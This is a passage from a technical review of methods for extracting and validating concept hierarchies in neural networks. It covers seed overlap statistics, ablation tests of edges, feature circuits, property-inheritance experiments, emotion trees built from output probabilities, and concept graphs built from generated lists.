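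Some scoring rules make agreement with WordNet easy. Suppose an edge counts as correct whenever WordNet places the parent's name anywhere above the child's. WordNet places "entity" above every other noun, so if a labelling model gives that name to a feature active on 95 per cent of inputs, all the feature's accidental edges to children named with nouns will count as correct.

A fairer comparison would score the graph from a random network using the same labels and scoring method. One could also shuffle the node names and score the graph again. If neither changed the score much, the agreement would be weak evidence about the trained model. Cases where common usage departs from the taxonomy are especially useful. For example, the "pool" grouping would be an error by WordNet's taxonomy, but it may describe CLIP correctly.

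### Comparing the edges of two runs

Suppose two runs with different seeds each give a graph with 2,000 nodes and 3,000 edges, so the usual summary of node and edge counts is the same for both. Matching the features shows that 1,000 nodes appear in both graphs. Between these shared nodes, run A has 900 edges and run B has 800. Of these, 270 edges appear in both runs and point in the same direction.

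Only 270 of run A's 3,000 edges therefore return, or 9 per cent. The Jaccard index for the complete graphs is

$$\frac{270}{3000 + 3000 - 270} \approx 0.047$$

Among edges that both runs could have drawn, it is higher:

$$\frac{270}{900 + 800 - 270} \approx 0.19$$

To find the overlap expected by chance, we can start by placing the edges at random. The 1,000 shared nodes form 999,000 ordered pairs, so the expected number of edges in common is

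$$\frac{900 \times 800}{999{,}000} \approx 0.72$$

By this standard, an overlap of 270 is about 375 times what chance would give. But this assumes that every node is equally likely to be a parent. Suppose five broad features have 100 children each in both runs. If each run picked those children at random from the other 999 nodes, each parent would have about $100 \times 100 / 999 = 10$ children in common between the runs, or 50 for all five. The results then look like this:

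| Edges between shared nodes | Run A | Run B | In both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the five broad parents | 500 | 500 | 110 | 50 |
| From other parents | 400 | 300 | 160 | 0.1 |
| All | 900 | 800 | 270 | 50 |

The total of 270 is now only 5.4 times the 50 expected by chance. The maximum is 800, so the overlap covers $(270 - 50)/(800 - 50)$, or 29 per cent, of the possible increase over chance. The evidence is also uneven, because chance could account for nearly half of the returning edges from the broad parents but almost none of those from other parents.

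Even this calculation treats all children as equally likely, although common and rare features behave differently under a threshold. A better estimate would shuffle the activations in each run, rebuild both graphs and count the edges they share. Shuffling matters most for features that are nearly always active, because their accidental edges would recur across seeds but also after shuffling, so the estimate would include them in the overlap expected by chance.

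## Testing whether the model uses the structure

An edge in the extracted graph can appear with every random seed and disappear after shuffling, yet have no effect on the model's behavior. To test whether a model uses a relation, researchers have to change something inside the model or give it a task that depends on the relation.

### Readable and used

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* reports separate scores for these two properties. For each level of a hierarchy, the researchers learned a direction for every parent, such as "part of France". A parent counts as readable if the child's activation has a larger dot product with that parent's direction than with any other parent's. To test whether the model uses the directions, they gave it a prompt such as "Paris is part of", subtracted the direction for France from the activation at "Paris" in every layer,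 and added the direction for Germany. The edit succeeded if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

The scores cover only examples that all four models already knew:

| Model | People: readable | People: edit works | Organisms: readable | Organisms: edit works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
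| Qwen3 8B | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

In Qwen3 14B, the parent of an organism can be read 80 per cent of the time, but the edit changes the answer only 12 per cent of the time. The model may not use these directions much, the edit may have been too weak, or the model may have the same information at another token.

A high score is ambiguous too, because a direction that only makes the word "Germany" more likely would also score well. A stricter test would ask the edited model which language people speak in Paris. If the direction places Paris in Germany, the answer should move towards German.

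### Testing one edge

Suppose a graph of a language model has an edge from "dog" to "corgi". Removing "dog" and reading "corgi" in the same layer would show only whether their directions overlap, since the model has computed nothing in between. The test therefore needs two layers, with a dictionary for each and both features matched across them:

1. Collect a few hundred texts that activate both features, and record the value of "corgi" in layer 12.
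2. Run the model again without "dog" in layer 8, by subtracting its direction times its value, and record "corgi" in layer 12 again.
3. Repeat this with 50 features that have no path to "corgi" in the graph but are as frequent as "dog" and about as strong on these texts.
4. Remove "dog" again and measure 50 unconnected features that match "corgi" in frequency and strength.
5. Reverse the roles by removing "corgi" in layer 8 and measuring "dog" in layer 12, again with matched features for comparison.

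The results might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

| Removed in layer 8 | Measured in layer 12 | Average fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | "corgi" | 30% | – |
| 50 matched features | "corgi" | 6% | 14% |
| "dog" | 50 matched features | 5% | 12% |
| "corgi" | "dog" | 8% | – |
| 50 matched features | "dog" | 6% | 15% |

Removing "dog" weakens "corgi" far more than removing any matched feature does, and it has little effect on unconnected features. Removing "corgi" barely affects "dog". This asymmetry fits an is-a relation, in which the child implies the parent but not the reverse.

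Part of the fall occurs without any computation by the layers in between, because the residual stream carries the effect of removing "dog" forward and weakens any later feature that overlaps with its direction. If "dog" had a value of 4 and its direction has a dot product of 0.05 with the later "corgi" encoder, the overlap accounts for a fall of 0.2. If "corgi" fell from 2.0 to 1.4, the layers in between account for the other 0.4, or 20 per cent of its original value. The falls for the matched features need the same correction.

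Fifty comparisons are enough to test one edge. But an unrelated feature would rank first in a group of 51 about 2 per cent of the time by chance, so a graph with thousands of edges needs a stricter test.

Shen and colleagues ran a similar comparison for single features of their adaptive graph SAE, using 416 prompts about the first letters of words. Removing the best feature for a letter changed the model's score for that letter by 3.91 on average, and adding it changed the score by 4.79. Random directions of the same size and unrelated features changed it by at most 0.14. This is strong evidence that the features affect the output, but the experiment did not test any parent-child edges. Steering cat-face features in Stable Diffusion did not test them either.

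### Indirect effects and feature circuits

To find out which features contribute to a particular output, researchers can measure each feature's indirect effect. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compare two inputs that should lead to different outputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Their measure of the output is

$$m(x) = \log P(\text{are} \mid x) - \log P(\text{is} \mid x)$$

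and the indirect effect of a feature *a* is

$$\text{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $x_{\text{clean}}$ is "The teacher", and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the feature's value on "The teachers". "Do" means the researcher sets the feature to this value while the model runs on the original input. Suppose *m* is −3 for the singular and 3 for the plural. If changing one feature raises *m* from −3 to −1, the indirect effect is 2, a third of the full difference.

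Testing every feature this way would take one run of the model per feature. Marks and colleagues therefore estimated the effects from the gradient, which gives the change in *m* for a small change in each feature. If the gradient is 0.4 and the feature's value rises by 4, the estimate is 1.6. Estimating the effects of all features takes three passes through the model. The estimates were too low in the earliest layers, so the researchers averaged the gradient over ten points between the feature's two values.

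They kept the features with large effects, scored the connections between them in a similar way, and called the result a feature circuit. One circuit in Pythia-70M covers sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does" instead of "do". Some of its features detect whether the main noun is singular or plural, others detect the boundary of the clause, and the rest promote the matching verb form.

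To measure how much of the model's performance a circuit *C* explains, they replaced everything outside it with average values:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *M* is the whole model and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. Across four kinds of sentence, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance, compared with about 1,500 neurons for half of it. However, the 86-node circuit that the researchers examined in detail had a faithfulness of only 0.21. The circuits also include error nodes, which stand for whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so features with readable labels explain only part of what it does.

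People can still use the features to change a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. When a person removed the features that seemed to be about gender, accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent.

An edge in a feature circuit shows that one feature affects another during the model's computation, while an edge in a concept hierarchy shows that one concept is a kind or part of another, so an edge can be correct in one graph and absent from the other. "Dog" is a kind of "animal", but the word "corgi" may activate both features separately, so that removing either leaves the other unchanged. The model may also compute "dog" from "corgi", in which case the circuit's arrow runs from child to parent instead of from parent to child. A circuit can also contain edges that don't belong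 in a hierarchy, since the end of a clause can affect the choice of verb without being a kind of verb or part of one. The transcoder graph of the biology textbook also describes possible routes of computation, so its arrows need not match a taxonomy.

A hierarchy can appear in circuits even when no directed edge connects the parent concept to the child. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes groups of features that affected how Gemma 2 2B named the class, order and family of 26 animals. For a given species, the group for its class was generally contained in the group for its order, which was contained in the group for its family. Clustering the species by their shared features gave a reasonably accurate taxonomy. But Gemma 2 2B made mistakes on the task, and using the groups to steer the model worked poorly.

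### Whether members inherit from their category

If a model uses an is-a relation, it should apply new information about a category to its members. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested this in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* with invented properties, such as "daxable". They told a model that dogs are daxable and asked whether corgis are too. Since the word has no meaning, the model cannot answer from memory.

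Members usually resemble their category, so a model could answer correctly by judging similarity alone. To separate membership from similarity, the researchers used 2,016 pairs of a member and its category, and an equal number of pairs of a non-member and a category. Half of the non-members were similar to the category. One measure of similarity came from people's judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out. By this measure, a bee (0.92) is closer to "bird" than a penguin is (0.82).

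With pairs chosen by this measure, four language models gave the right answer 79 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On average, they favoured "yes" for members even when similarity was low, but the probability of "yes" also rose with similarity, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.68. These correlations overstate the effect of similarity apart from membership, because the researchers represented each category by the average of its members, which automatically puts members close to it.

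They then looked for the part of the activation that represents whether B is a kind of A. Their method learns a rotation of the activation space and copies some of the rotated coordinates from one prompt to another. For example, it might copy them from a prompt about birds and orchids into one about birds and robins. If these coordinates represent category membership, the answer should change from "yes" to "no". The copying worked best around the last token of the second noun. It worked less well in a control where the model had to answer with one of two arbitrary words instead of "yes" or "no".

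On a balanced set of pairs, the result matched the prediction 80 to 85 per cent of the time. The rate was only 63 to 67 per cent for dissimilar members of a category, such as penguins for "bird", and similar non-members, such as bees. With a similarity measure based on word meanings, the rate fell less, from 86–90 to 81–85 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models do not represent category membership separately from similarity.

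The conclusion is plausible, but the success rates on the balanced pairs are very close to the models' own accuracy, so mistakes elsewhere in the models may limit the score. The models probably also make more mistakes on the difficult pairs. Comparing the success rate with the models' accuracy on the difficult pairs alone would show how much of the fall comes from the copied coordinates.

### A taxonomy of invented words

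With real categories, we also don't know what the model's training data said about them. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by adding a made-up hierarchy to the training data. It arranged eight invented things, with names such as "bisder" and "ruper", in a tree with three levels of branching. The categories had no names, so the model could learn them only from sentences about properties that their members shared.

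The researchers continued training Pythia and OLMo 2 models on ordinary text, with 4 of the 32 sequences in each batch containing these sentences. They taught the model one extra property *P* of a single thing, then measured the probability of *P* for its closest relative *E*. For comparison, they used properties $C_i$ that the model had learned for things in other categories:

$$\text{advantage} = \log p(P \mid E) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(C_i \mid E)$$

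If *P* has a probability of 0.02 and each of the others 0.005, the advantage is log 4, or about 1.39. The score is positive if the property spreads more easily within a category than between categories.

The difference was positive in the trained models. It disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, which is good evidence that the model had learned the planted categories. Clustering activations from a middle layer of OLMo 2 1B also recovered the tree exactly, whereas the same procedure failed before training.

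The advantage was greater when the model had trained on more ordinary text before the planted facts, but smaller in larger models given the same data. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models need categories less because they can memorise each fact separately. In support of this, they found that larger Pythia models memorised the facts faster.

This experiment tests the link between data, activations and behaviour more directly than any study of real words. It does not show that the tree in the activations causes the behaviour, because the researchers did not change the activations. It also cannot separate the effect of categories from the effect of similarity, since things in the same planted category share more properties by design.

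*Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) tests transfer differently, by training models to recognise specific things in pictures, such as parrots and koalas, without teaching them broader categories such as "bird" or "animal". The models could still recognise the broader categories in new pictures, apparently using what the language model had learned from text.

### A tree of emotions from output probabilities

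Graphs can also come from a model's outputs, without access to its activations. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, built trees of emotions from next-word probabilities. They had GPT-4o write 5,000 sentences about emotional situations and added "The emotion in this sentence is" to each. They then recorded the probability that each Llama model gave to each of 135 emotion words.

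If $Y_{na}$ is the probability of emotion *a* after sentence *n*, the overlap between two emotions is

$$C_{ab} = \sum_n Y_{na}\,Y_{nb}$$

Emotion *a* becomes a child of *b* if

$$\frac{C_{ab}}{\sum_i C_{ai}} > t \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{C_{ab}}{\sum_i C_{ib}} < \frac{C_{ab}}{\sum_i C_{ai}}$$

where *t* is a threshold. Suppose a model gives "joy" 0.6 and "optimism" 0.3 after a sentence about a new job, and "joy" 0.9 and "optimism" 0 after one about a party. Other emotion words share the remaining 0.1 each time. The overlap is 0.18. Dividing by the total for "optimism" gives 0.18/0.3 = 0.6, and dividing by the total for "joy" gives 0.18/1.5 = 0.12. With a threshold of 0.3, "optimism" becomes a child of "joy".

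The overlap is the same in both directions, so the second condition holds whenever *b* has the larger total. The parent is therefore always the word the model gives more probability to overall. "Joy" may have a high total because it is a broader emotion or just because it is a more common word.

The words are also alternatives for the same position in the sentence. If the model gave "optimism" a probability of 1 in the new job example, "joy" would have a probability of 0. The edge between them would then disappear, although optimism would still be a kind of joy. The tree therefore depends on the model spreading probability over several words, unlike a graph of features, where "dog" and "corgi" can both be fully active.

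GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters produced trees that grew larger and deeper with model size. Okawa and colleagues compared the Llama trees with an emotion wheel that psychologists built from human judgements. The correlation between the groupings was 0.38 for the smallest Llama model, 0.64 for the middle one and 0.51 for the largest. Agreement did not rise steadily with model size, although tree depth did. Similar trees appeared when the researchers used Reddit comments instead of GPT-4o's sentences, so GPT-4o is unlikely to be the only source of the structure.

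The researchers also asked 60 people to assign 135 scenarios to six broad emotions and compared their mistakes with those of Llama 405B. When told to answer as a woman, the model often mistook anger for fear, as the women in the study did. But the women were more accurate than the men, whereas the model was more accurate when answering as a man. This comparison does not test the tree's edges.

When Okawa and colleagues clustered the models' internal representations of the same emotions, the groups differed from those in the psychological literature. They take this as a reason to prefer the output tree, which makes sense if the aim is to match human categories. But the models could group emotions differently from psychologists, and an accurate description of their internals would then include that difference.

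### Concept graphs from generated lists

In *DecompressionLM*, Hong and You (2026) build graphs from text that a model generates. They prompt the model for concepts in a field, such as United States law, and collect 8,192 short lists. To make the lists repeatable, they replace random choices with a fixed series of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model gives "contract" a probability of 0.5, "tort" 0.3 and "estoppel" 0.2 as the first word, the three words cover the ranges 0–0.5, 0.5–0.8 and 0.8–1, so 0.75 selects "tort". The position of 0.75 within that range then determines the next word in the same way.

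Hong and You define an edge as two concepts occurring in the same generated sequence, but their algorithm links only concepts that are next to each other in a list. An arrow from "negligence" to "contract" means that the model listed "contract" right after "negligence", which doesn't imply that either is a kind or part of the other.

They used the graphs to compare compressed copies of the same model, which store each weight with fewer bits. For Qwen2.5-7B, with lists of up to 16 tokens about United States law, they found:

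| Version | Concepts | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 384 | 988 |
| 4-bit copy, AWQ method | 1,052 | 2,736 |
| 4-bit copy, GPTQ method | 55 | 85 |

The AWQ copy probably does not store nearly three times as much legal knowledge as the model it came from. It likely spreads probability over more words, so more concepts appear in the lists. Hong and You warn that their method measures the outputs a model can produce under one sampling procedure, not everything it has stored.

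They also say that perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, misses these changes. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, this was true of the AWQ copy, whose perplexity was 2.67, compared with the original's 2.51. But the GPTQ copy had a perplexity of around 100,000, so its failure was easy to see without a graph.

They searched a database of court decisions for 200 concepts from each of 21 models. On average, 27.8 per cent of the concepts were missing from the database, and models that scored better on a law test tended to have fewer missing concepts. The search supports the graphs' nodes but did not check their edges. The graphs also vary between runs. With 2,048 lists per run, the Jaccard overlap between the concepts in two runs was 0.316, so two runs of equal size would share about 48 per cent of their concepts. Random sampling gave a slightly lower overlap of 0.279.

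### When the two kinds of graph agree or disagree

A graph built from a model's internal features and one built from its output probabilities may both place "optimism" under "joy". If the features come from the last layer, this agreement is weak evidence that the relation matters to the output, because the model computes its output probabilities directly from that layer. Agreement is better evidence when the features come from a middle layer, but the two graphs could still match because both reflect which words occur together in the training text.

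If a relation appears inside the model but not in its answers, the model may not use it, or the prompt may not have called for it. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven language models with versions that had further training on pictures. The two models in each pair had nearly the same hierarchy in their output word vectors, with correlations of at least 0.95, and most pairs did about equally well on direct questions such as whether a cat is an animal. But in six of the seven pairs, the version trained on pictures did better on questions about a written scene that required the same knowledge, such as that a dog in the scene counts as an animal. A graph of the word vectors would not have predicted this difference. Qin and colleagues conclude that training on pictures improved the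 models' use of the knowledge more than the knowledge itself.

If the relation appears only in the outputs, the dictionary may have lost it through absorption, or the prompt may have produced the relation. Sobotka and colleagues trained models on one grouping of invented things, then prompted them with examples that supported a different grouping. After enough examples, the models extended new properties according to the prompt's grouping, although their weights had not changed.

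Changing the internal feature and measuring the output again would connect the two graphs. In the sentence about the new job, the model gave "joy" a probability of 0.6, "optimism" 0.3 and other emotions 0.1. Suppose removing the internal "joy" feature reduces the probability of the word "joy" to zero. If the other words kept their relative probabilities, "optimism" would rise to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If it fell to 0.2 instead, and removing matched features did not have the same effect, that would be good evidence that the model's use of "optimism" depends on its representation of "joy".
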